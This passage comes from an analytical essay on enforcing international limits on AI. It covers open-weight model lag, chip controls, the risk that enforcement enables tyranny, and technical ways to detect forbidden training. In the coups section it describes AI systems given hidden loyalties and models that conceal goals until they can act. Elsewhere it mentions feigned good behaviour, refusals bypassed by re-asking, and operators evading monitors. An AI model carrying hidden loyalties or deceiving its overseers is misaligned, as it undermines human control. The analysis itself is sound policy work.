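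Dodge and Hochberg also believe in the physical bottleneck that Kapoor and Narayanan deny. They want the United States and its allies to withhold chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access from China, and they cite estimates that these chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years. They admit that enforcement is leaky today. Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. They disagree with the supporters of a treaty about who should control the bottleneck, and for what purpose.

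### How far behind are open-weight models?

Several studies test the claim that rivals catch up within months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, scored each leading open-weight model on a broad index and found the date when a public closed model first reached that score. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measure hacking skill. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

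| What the test measured | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best Chinese model, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, best American model, December 2026 | 6 months | Raschka |
| General ability, average from January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Various abilities, public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
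| Various abilities, private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the lag lasts months, though "a few months" may be too short. The lag is longer on private tests, which suggests that public tests make open-weight models look better than they are, perhaps because developers tune their models to familiar questions. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The lag does not seem to be disappearing either, since an earlier Epoch AI estimate put the average at three months.

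Even if the lag stays steady, increasingly dangerous abilities keep becoming public. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a Chinese open-weight model had matched a leading closed model from June at attacking simulated computer networks. Such models are also often cheap. In AISI's July tests, one long attack run cost about $85 with a closed model and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper model did not get as far. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers usually only had to ask again. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that early access for defenders is useful.

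These figures all come from a world where nobody limits training, so followers always have newer models to copy. Dodge and Hochberg think, for example, that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained a model on the outputs of Western ones. The lag therefore shows how quickly a restriction on sharing existing models would lose its effect. It is much weaker evidence about a cap on training that applied to everyone.

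### The gap in chips

Supporters of enforcement can also reply that countries with similar models can have very different amounts of computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, by Epoch AI's count, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. So there is a physical bottleneck in making and acquiring chips, though not in copying models. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

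The same numbers should worry those supporters, though. China has roughly a seventh of America's share of the chips, plus whatever its companies rent abroad, yet its best open-weight model is only about three months behind. Export controls alone would therefore not stop a rival from training a dangerous system, because the rival would keep the chips it already has.

### Resilience against a system that escapes control

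People can accept that AI could become extremely dangerous and still reject nonproliferation. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, takes seriously the possibility that misuse could kill millions, yet expects a strict nonproliferation regime to be ineffective and to damage freedom. But Toner's argument, like most of Kapoor and Narayanan's, concerns people who misuse AI. Defences against criminals can improve after each attack, whereas the superintelligence that Scher and colleagues fear might leave nobody able to recover.

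Kapoor and Narayanan call this danger speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could settle the question. They expect organisations to give AI systems important powers only after the systems have proved reliable in less important work. A system might pretend to behave well until it had enough power to stop, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem and say better AI will help detect it. Many defences against human attackers would also work against a hostile AI system.

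Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the two dangers can call for opposite policies. Most of the resilience measures in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help in either case. Others, including open-weight releases and competition between developers, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. For open-weight models, changing course could only stop new releases, because no government can recall copies people have already downloaded.

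## The case that enforcement powers are the greater danger

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that rules on AI can stay enforceable, while other critics worry about what happens if they can. These critics argue that a regime able to stop every violator could also stop every opponent. That power would attract people who want to misuse it, and even well-meaning officials would have reasons to extend it. If the regime covered the whole world, there would be no outside country to overthrow it, show that an alternative worked better, or shelter people who fled. Abuses that might have ended within a generation in one country could then be locked in.

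This argument combines points from different writers, several of whom reject some of it. Bostrom described many of the dangers in the same paper where he made the case for stronger policing.

### From stopping violators to suppressing opponents

To show what complete preventive policing might look like, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device that sends video and sound to AI systems, which look for signs that the wearer is preparing an attack. He acknowledges that it could also help despots protect themselves from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. People who knew that everything they did was recorded might stop saying anything unusual.

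Leaving such a system switched off does not remove the danger, which Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes a 2013 warning about cameras in every home that the authorities may activate only with a warrant. They might respect that rule for many years, but the cameras would be hard to get rid of, and a later government could ignore the rule. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a more reckless one begun in a crisis. He adds that even if the project made totalitarianism more likely, protection from mass destruction might be worth the extra risk.

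In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would make catastrophe more likely overall, even if nobody cared about freedom for its own sake. The state could protect humanity only while it stayed in power, so it would have to find and crush dissent. Tabarrok guesses that at least 15 percent of people would strongly resist it, and killing that many would meet Bostrom's own definition of devastation. The state would also have a reason to suppress harmless inventions, because new industries create newly powerful people who demand a say in government, as merchants and industrialists did in feudal Europe. And it would want better weapons and surveillance AI than anyone else, so it would develop some of the technologies it was meant to control.

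All this assumes that the state keeps serving its purpose, which Tabarrok also doubts. Most governments subsidise farming and fossil fuels because the subsidies benefit small, well-organised groups, even though they harm everyone else. Such groups would have more to gain from a world government, and voters would find it harder to follow what it was doing.

These are good reasons to fear a world state with near-total surveillance, but Bostrom analyses that arrangement without recommending it overall, and neither Plan A nor the draft treaty proposes it. Tabarrok thinks a moderate version has much better prospects. He notes that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and that some international policing of the riskiest technologies might reduce the danger without creating a global state. The danger from enforcement powers therefore depends largely on how intrusive enforcement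 would have to be to work on AI.

Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that a limit on computation would work only if governments watched everyone's machines, because people can train models on the graphics chips in gaming computers and link those computers over the internet. He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable models. But three years later, linking gaming computers was still a poor way to train a leading model. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful training run spread across separate locations had reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of leading models by July 2026, and even that run used specialised AI chips.

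Howard argues that safety rules would make access to AI unequal, and his argument doesn't depend on home computers. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, any more than they can for a pen. A regulator that demands safety will therefore push companies to keep the model itself and offer the public only a restricted service. The people inside those companies would have far more power than their customers. Others would try to steal the model, take over the company or gain control of the agency that issues licences. Howard thinks a licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world", because it would decide who could build the most powerful technology.

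Unequal access can also arise without a licensing law. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic was choosing to keep one of its models, Mythos, from the public. A licensing law would still make the inequality harder to end, since a newcomer would need official permission to compete. Howard would rather let everyone have the models and regulate how people use them, for instance by requiring people to disclose when they connect one to sensitive infrastructure. This fits his view that a model can do no harm until somebody uses it. Scher and colleagues reject that view because they fear a system that pursues its own goals whatever its users intend.

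### Why abuse might never end

Bad governments usually fall or change eventually. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether a worldwide one would too. In extracts he posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), he observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. China changed course after Mao's death, and Hitler's rule ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years.

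Caplan asks whether these totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky. He argues that such a regime outlives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. But while freer countries exist, the regime must let its future leaders learn from them, or it will fall dangerously far behind. What those future leaders see abroad tends to undermine their faith in the system. A regime that ruled the whole world wouldn't face this choice. Caplan therefore fears any technology that helps solve the problem of succession and any movement towards world government.

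In a passage from the chapter quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand years. He warns that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for creating one, so that uniting against a threat turns out to be more dangerous than the threat. Yet he adds that he has never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. The 5 percent is admittedly guesswork, and because it covers every route to such a government, it doesn't estimate the danger from enforcing rules on AI or show that this danger is greater than that from AI itself.

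Bostrom similarly worries that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the rulers might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better system. With separate countries, people can see how their government compares with others, and those who dislike their own can sometimes leave.

Others who take the danger seriously still think it unlikely. A writer at The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, guesses that even if a world government already existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50 percent. The overview *Stable totalitarianism* says that the path to such a regime "involves multiple unlikely steps". The regime would first have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. A global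 enforcement body would make the first step easier, because whoever captured it would not have to conquer anyone.

### Rulers who no longer need people

Caplan's argument is about how a regime ends from the top, but regimes also depend on the people who carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check. Today even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to govern and workers to keep the economy going. Anyone trying to seize power illegally has to persuade enough of them to help, or at least to stand aside.

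Davidson and colleagues consider AI systems that are better than top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They describe three ways in which a few people, or even one person, could use such systems to take over a country, including an established democracy:

- A head of state could replace officials and troops with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Military competition might push governments to adopt these systems before they had proper safeguards.
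- The head of an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty. Each generation of AI could build the same loyalty into the next, until armies were using systems that secretly served one person. Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it.
- A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into military robots that the state already has.

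A plotter would need to control only part of the army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

To show how large a loyal workforce might be, Davidson and colleagues cite a forecast that the biggest AI company could have 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030, or about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP per second at realistic speeds. Estimates of the computation done by a human brain run from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. If AI systems were as efficient as brains, the company could run between a million and ten billion of them at once. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain does, but even the low end would give one person a staff of a million tireless experts.

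After the coup, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little, because AI systems could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could even replace the supporters who helped in the takeover. Davidson and colleagues think such rulers might stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue their goals. That would be the kind of solution to the succession problem that Caplan feared.

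Davidson and colleagues note that if coup plotters controlled only one state, other states could prevent them from locking in their rule. But a coup in the country that leads in AI might give the plotters control over the rest of the world, if that country's lead were large enough.

Most of these dangers would exist without any rules on AI. A company that won an unregulated race might have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Enforcement makes a coup easier if it leaves one project far ahead, and harder if it keeps several developers close together. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. They make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power, and believe countermeasures could make the risk very low.

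### Who approves the next system?

Some people who worry about concentrated power also want to slow AI down. One is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself. In a March 2026 essay, he argues that governments should try hard to gain the ability to restrain AI when safety requires it. His "most salient concern" about restraint doing more harm than good is that it might concentrate power.

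The difficulty comes from allowing AI development to continue as well as stopping it. Carlsmith thinks this is manageable within one country. A company could give a regulator evidence that its next system will be safe, and the regulator could approve or reject the plan without owning any AI. Similarly, the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building them, and several companies still compete to sell them.

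Rival states may have no neutral body to review AI systems for approval. Suppose the United States wants approval for a more capable system. Its evidence of safety would probably reveal how the system works. If some of the reviewers came from China, or secretly worked for it, the US government would assume its methods would leak. Any secret Chinese project could then use them to catch up sooner with the systems approved under the agreement. China would have the same fear about American reviewers.

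Carlsmith considers several ways out:

- **Share the methods openly.** This would cancel the leading country's advantage in algorithms, which its security services would find hard to accept.
- **Approve nothing.** Everyone would simply stop, but Carlsmith doubts that states could sustain this for decades. He also wants researchers to use the time to study real AI systems.
- **Let one country or coalition decide for everyone.** It would need no outside reviewers, but it would hold both the most capable AI and the power to deny it to others.

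He also hopes AI-assisted checks might let reviewers confirm that a system is safe without learning its secrets, though he does not claim to have a solution.

Carlsmith worries most about arrangements that merge AI development into one project, or that rely on a single country with overwhelming military power to enforce the rules. An international coalition that shared all its methods would be one form of merger. But how much sharing concentrates power depends on who can see the methods. If only members can see them, only the coalition can build leading systems. Plan A avoids a single project by having companies publish their methods to everyone, but it still requires persuading the leading country to give up its secrets.

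The draft treaty largely avoids the approval problem for advanced systems, because it would ban them until its demanding conditions were met. But it would have to police research instead, which Carlsmith finds more frightening than controlling chips. Someone can improve an algorithm without building anything an inspector could see from outside. Governments could be highly confident that nobody in any country was doing so in secret only with surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary in itself". If the treaty's milder methods, such as interviews and whistleblowers, left too much doubt, governments would have to accept the doubt or watch researchers more closely.

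Carlsmith nonetheless supports work towards restraint. Unrestrained AI development can also concentrate power, in companies as well as governments, and a slower pace would give legislatures and courts more time to prepare. He doesn't try to settle which effect is larger. But he warns people who favour restraint for fear of losing control of AI not to assume that restraint also protects against tyranny.

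### Chip registers and prescription drugs

Critics of Plan A called its rules on chips an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". In his July 2026 reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares them with US controls on potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Manufacturers must register with the government and accept inspections. Pharmacies must do much the same and protect their stock from theft. The system annoys doctors and patients and sometimes causes shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and the rules have not turned the country into a police state. Alexander expects chip rules to be easier to enforce because AI chips come from fewer, bigger companies.

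Alexander also points to controls that already exist. In January 2026, six months before Plan A appeared, the Trump administration adopted a policy on selling certain AI chips to China. It required chipmakers to identify their customers, make sure those customers identified their own, and certify the physical security of the places that would use the chips. He saw none of Plan A's critics object. Banks already report suspicious payments, and OpenAI's staff already review some users' conversations. After a mass shooting in Canada in February, OpenAI disclosed that about a dozen of its employees had debated whether to alert the authorities to the killer's account. Plan A would reduce surveillance in one respect, because it would stop consumer AI services from retaining users' data.

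The comparison with medicines works well for registers and inspections, but less well for the power to halt the chips. No drug regulator can immediately shut down a rival country's pharmacies or limit how effective every medicine in the world may be. Such powers over AI can do great damage if misused, even without surveillance of ordinary citizens.

Another objection is that chips have far more uses than most things governments control. Uranium in large quantities is mainly useful for bombs and generating electricity. An inspector can check that a power station uses it peacefully without knowing what anyone does with the electricity. But chips do customers' work directly, so checking what they are computing could expose those customers' business or private affairs. Plan A limits this problem by restricting checks to training runs and declared code. Trying to identify every dangerous use would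 require inspecting much more.

Alexander also discusses cocaine, a more worrying case than Xanax. Bans on it led to armed raids without warning, street searches and powerful cartels. He distinguishes these harms of enforcement from the burden a rule imposes directly, and he thinks chip rules would cause little of the former. The contrast between the two drugs suggests what might change his conclusion. Officials can concentrate on factories and pharmacies if most of a drug passes through them, but enforcement moves into streets and homes when many small producers and sellers can bypass them. AI chips are now more like Xanax. If people could train dangerous systems on equipment that fitted in a spare room, a government determined to keep its rule would have to search many homes.

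### The costs Alexander concedes

Alexander accepts that Plan A would restrict freedom. It would make chips one of the most heavily regulated industries. He summarises this as a move from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulation to the 95th, though the underlying estimates vary. His own was from the 40th to the 75th, while a chip expert he consulted said from the 20th to the 95th. The plan might also require a temporary tax on phones and computers if their production grew too quickly.

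The third drawback is that the ban would end the release of new open-weight models after 2030. Nobody would search people's computers for old ones. Alexander suggests that the ban might make little difference. The latest open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and if a leading model costs $10 billion in 2030, companies may no longer want to give theirs away. But that is a guess, and companies were still releasing open-weight models in December 2026.

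Open-weight models matter to this argument because no government or company can censor or withdraw a copy that someone already has. Plan A tries to provide similar protection through competition, since a person who disliked one country's AI services could use another's. But Alexander points out that the US government can order foreign companies to block American users, and that in his experience they always comply. Some people would get around the block with software that hides their location. Running an open-weight model also takes technical skill, so he thinks the same people might be protected either way, but he still considers the ban on open-weight models a real drawback.

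The ban would do more harm if, as Alexander fears, a government adopted it without the duty to publish algorithms. People would then lose open-weight models without gaining a wider choice of developers. Supporters of the plan can't answer this objection by citing its text, because the objection is that governments would pass only part of it.

### Which premises each side rejects

Tabarrok and Howard think that strong enforcement would have to reach deep into society and would then attract abuse. Carlsmith shares this worry about agreements between rival states, especially if they try to police research, but he rejects the idea that it applies to most domestic regulation. Bostrom accepts that surveillance and world government could lead to permanent tyranny, but he doesn't think this settles the matter, because the alternative might be the devastation of civilisation.

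Scher and colleagues can say that their limits on chips would leave most people alone, but the treaty would also restrict the work of AI researchers. To defend that restriction, they have to argue that superintelligence is the worse danger.

Alexander rejects the claim that stopping violators requires power over everyone, at least while AI depends on specialised chips. He doesn't deny that governments may abuse the powers they get, as his doubts about a half-adopted Plan A show. Plan A also rejects the assumption that enforcement would eliminate all rivals. The United States and China would each keep the ability to stop the other's chips, and neither would govern the other's people. In Caplan's terms, each would still have a competitor it could fall behind and a different society its future leaders could see.

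That protection lasts only while the two governments remain rivals. Together they would control almost all the world's AI chips, and both might come to prefer an arrangement that kept other countries and their own citizens from challenging them. Other countries would have little say in the rules, and without their own chip factories they could do little to resist.

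## Whether violations can be detected

People who want strict enforcement and people who fear it often assume that enforcers could spot a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten examine that assumption for agreements that control AI chips. They describe three tasks for enforcers: watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden capacity. Hidden capacity means AI chips or data centres that enforcers don't know about and that could be used to break the rule. The eight proposals they compared concentrate on chips that inspectors already monitor. But they think finding hidden capacity is the task most likely to fail, and that without it inspectors would see "only the compute that actors choose to show".

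### How long a forbidden training run takes

How hard a violation is to detect depends on how many chips it requires and for how long. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second during training, which is well below its rated speed, those 16 would need about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A data centre with 10,000 H100s would reach it in about three days. Training speed does not increase in exact proportion to the number of chips, but the gap between three days and five years is far too large for that to matter.

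Inspectors who visited a known data centre once a month could miss a three-day run, so they would need equipment that monitors the chips all the time. A violator using a hidden site doesn't have to finish between inspections, so it can use fewer chips for longer and choose a site small enough to escape notice.

These figures depend heavily on the limit. Four of the eight proposals set a limit on the size of training runs, and two of those set it at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit. The same 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach that limit.

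### Watching known data centres

An inspector who walks through a data centre can count the chips but can't see what they are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore combine on-site inspectors with tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, security features inside the chips, and checks that repeat some of the declared work.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether electricity use can reveal forbidden training. Kimpson recorded the current flowing into a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, for 23.4 hours while it was idle, training a model or doing inference (using a finished model to answer requests). Kimpson then fitted a statistical model only to examples of idling and inference. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in one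 of five ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre had its own monitor with the same error rate, inspectors would get more than a thousand false alarms an hour. But a rate estimated from one alarm is very uncertain. A large training run should also set off many monitors at once, so inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms.

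A dishonest operator is a more serious problem, because the monitor learns from a recording of permitted work that the operator could tamper with. When the recording left out idle time, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle, which anyone would notice. But if the operator ran training during the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training later without raising any alarms on declared work. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely or make it themselves.

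Power readings can show that a chip is training, but not whether it is training the approved model. Inspectors can check that by repeating part of the declared work and comparing the results. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which network taps capture data passing through the data centre's network, and the operator commits to a record of the work before inspectors choose random pieces to recompute on isolated machines. A small sample can be enough. If 1 percent of the recorded pieces were false, recomputing 300 random pieces would expose at least one of them about 95 percent of the time.

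A violator could also leave the forbidden work out of the record. Baker and colleagues would compare the declared work with the total amount of computation the chips had done, estimated from power meters and other sensors. If the declared work explained only 80 percent of that total, inspectors would ask what the other 20 percent was for. They would need a good model of how much power each kind of work should use, and a way to allow for honest differences, because an AI model can give slightly different results when the same inference runs twice.

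#### Checking for any training or for the wrong training

A rule that allows only inference is easier to check than one that allows some training, because any sign of training is a violation. Kimpson tested the inference-only case. The draft treaty would permit some monitored training, so inspectors would also have to measure the size of each run. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that *AI 2040* recommends starting with inference and adding verified training later. Lui supports work on inference-only verification but warns against relying on it alone, since checks that could handle training would let some training continue.

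Cryptographic proofs might eventually replace some of the repeated work. An operator can use one to show that a computation happened as described, so the verifier does not have to redo it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that would let a company commit to a particular model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Proving a whole training run is harder. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang dispute recent analyses that considered such proofs impractical for the largest models.

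Engineers also need to know which rule they are building for, because a tool that shows which model a data centre is running may not help measure a training run. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* points out that some tools can check several rules while others work for only one, and asks governments and companies to decide which claims they most need to verify. Amodo develops verification tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

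Some developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which could help detect violations. A customer might split or modify a large job so that it no longer appears to fall under a rule. Seferis and Fist's *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* concludes that cloud companies could probably detect this, based on what they could realistically observe. But this depends on the cloud company cooperating with the enforcer, which a government running a secret project could prevent.

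#### Switching off what nobody can verify

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments can keep monitored chips under control even if these tools fall short, because somebody can cut the power to an entire facility and inspectors can then check that it stays off. They therefore call their arrangement sufficient, although they describe several of its parts as unfinished.

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, says that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Closing them would also stop permitted uses, including use of the existing models that the draft treaty lets people keep. Better tools would help governments enforce an agreement and let data centres reopen for permitted uses, which would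 make the agreement easier to accept.

### Auditing how companies divide their compute

A government might want to slow a company's research without closing its data centres or banning particular training runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes checking what share of each company's compute goes to making AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company reduces that share from about two-thirds to a fifth and uses most of the freed chips to serve customers.

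The company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. AI systems and human reviewers would then classify the jobs, separating capabilities research from customer service, safety research and other uses. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classified as capabilities research. An outside auditor would check the result.

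Classification is difficult because safety research can also make models more capable. Dean and Larsen count work with both effects as capabilities research but admit that many cases are unclear. A company could understate its capabilities share by counting unclear cases as safety research, without anyone telling an obvious lie. Executives might also deceive the auditor, or employees might deceive the executives. Dean and Larsen therefore want the reports to carry legal liability, to give chief executives and boards a strong reason to make sure the figures are right.

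They consider the basic audit too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. They estimated this figure rather than measuring it in a trial, and Larsen and Dean's post announcing the proposal says they are not very confident in any particular detail.

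An error of that size matters much more for some rules than for others. The post estimates that a 15 percent cap on compute for capabilities research would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year if the cap began in January 2027. If the error were 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company reporting 15 percent might really be using 21 percent. That would still be a large cut from two-thirds. But for a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6 percent is 60,000 chips, enough to complete a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP training run in about half a day. So the audit could support a slowdown, but it could not by itself enforce the draft treaty's ban.

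In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI research, short of switching off the chips, would require an audit of all of a company's compute. Suppose a rule requires a company to wait before using a new model for its own research. The company could obey on the chips that auditors watch and break the rule on others, so auditors need a complete account of its compute even though the rule doesn't mention compute. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the self-reporting that current rules rely on cannot replace outside checks.

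### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few factories make them. In the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse to let chips or chipmaking machines leave the system, and would halt production at any factory whose output inspectors could not track.

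Packaging is a second place to check the count. AI chips need an advanced packaging process that joins processors to fast memory. TSMC dominates this process, with a scale and quality no other company matches, and also fabricates most of the processors. A factory for leading AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this part of detection could work now. If tracking broke down, governments could still stop production.

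A tracking system can create a problem by losing even a few chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use data showing about 20.2 million leading AI chips in the world, so a hidden site with 1,000 chips would need only about one in every 20,000. They accept that stealing or diverting chips in transit becomes easier when a violator needs fewer. A register could at least show that chips had gone missing, and investigators would then know where to start looking.

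Successful tracking would also make hidden sites easier to deal with. No new chips could reach them, so inspectors would only have to find the chips that existed when the agreement began.

Koopmanschap and Barten, however, consider only technical feasibility. Chipmakers might resist the cost and the exposure of their trade secrets, and governments would have to admit inspectors to the factories in their countries. The analysis also leaves out consumer graphics chips, so it does not show whether someone could assemble a dangerous system from untracked hardware.

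### Finding the chips that already exist

Sales records and company documents show much more about who owns AI chips than about where they are. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. But the data centres it had located held only about three million chips, 15 percent of the total.

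The 15 percent is a poor guide to what governments could find, because Epoch AI was looking only for large data centres and used public sources such as building permits and satellite images. Governments could order owners to declare their chips and then inspect them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to trace 98.5 percent of chips, which would leave only about 300,000 of the 20.2 million missing. That would still be enough for 300 hidden sites with 1,000 chips each.

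#### What satellites can see

Satellites can search a country without its permission. They find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt facility, with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. The building can be as small as 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a group of towers beside such a small building stands out.

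Koopmanschap and Barten report that a satellite-image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample. It missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four is a small number, but the size and cooling of small data centres would also make them hard to identify. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

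The table compares facilities of four sizes, using the same training speed as before. The satellite ratings come from Koopmanschap and Barten and apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide.

| H100-equivalents | Steady power use | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Satellite detection | Others with similar power use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | Works | Large cryptocurrency mines |
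| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | Works | Factories, large hospital campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | Fails | Hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 9.5 months | Fails | Millions of ordinary businesses |

Under the draft treaty's limit, a site with 1,000 chips could therefore finish a forbidden run in a month without satellites detecting it, and a container with 100 chips could do so within a year. Inspectors would need other ways to find such sites. Under a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the 1,000-chip site would need about 79 years, and satellites could find most facilities large enough to matter. How long this advantage would last depends on how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a dangerous system.

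Scher and colleagues also deliberately set the treaty's limit low, so breaking it would not necessarily mean building a superintelligence. A hidden 1,000-chip site would use up some of that margin for error, but it would be catastrophic only if a training run of that size, or many of them, could produce a dangerous system.

#### Electricity records and other searches

Most commercial buildings use less electricity at night, but data centres use a lot around the clock. Inspectors could look for this pattern in electricity companies' records. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to visit individually. Inspectors would also have to rule out other heavy users. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, as well as smelters, paper mills and chemical plants that run continuously.

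At 0.1 megawatts, the number of data centres rises to between 10,000 and 30,000, and millions of other American businesses use about as much power. Electricity records alone could not identify the hidden site. If other evidence had narrowed the search, the records could still help by showing that a building that looks ordinary in photographs uses far more power than its declared business needs.

The other physical methods have similar limits. Aircraft and drones capture more detail than satellites, but a government can keep them out of its airspace. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are little use for searching a country. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much access the inspected country must grant. The access required matters most for hidden sites, because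 a government hiding one has good reason to refuse it.

#### What people might reveal

Whistleblowers, interviews, sales records and spies can expose a site that looks unremarkable from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten rate collecting this kind of information as the only method that still partly works at 100 H100-equivalents. But small sites leave fewer records and employ fewer people who might talk. Suppose, for illustration, that each worker independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting a secret project in a given year. A site with 500 workers would have about a 99 percent chance of being exposed within the year, while one with ten workers would have less than 10 percent.

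Deliberate concealment weakens all of these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They say the effect of concealment needs much more study. Their estimate that satellites can detect sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may find smaller ones. The true limit could therefore be higher or lower than the table suggests.

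### Combining methods, and which are ready

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and set out six "layers" of verification. They would not rely on any single layer, though each could in principle verify compliance on its own if governments developed it fully.

| Layer | Main difficulty | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
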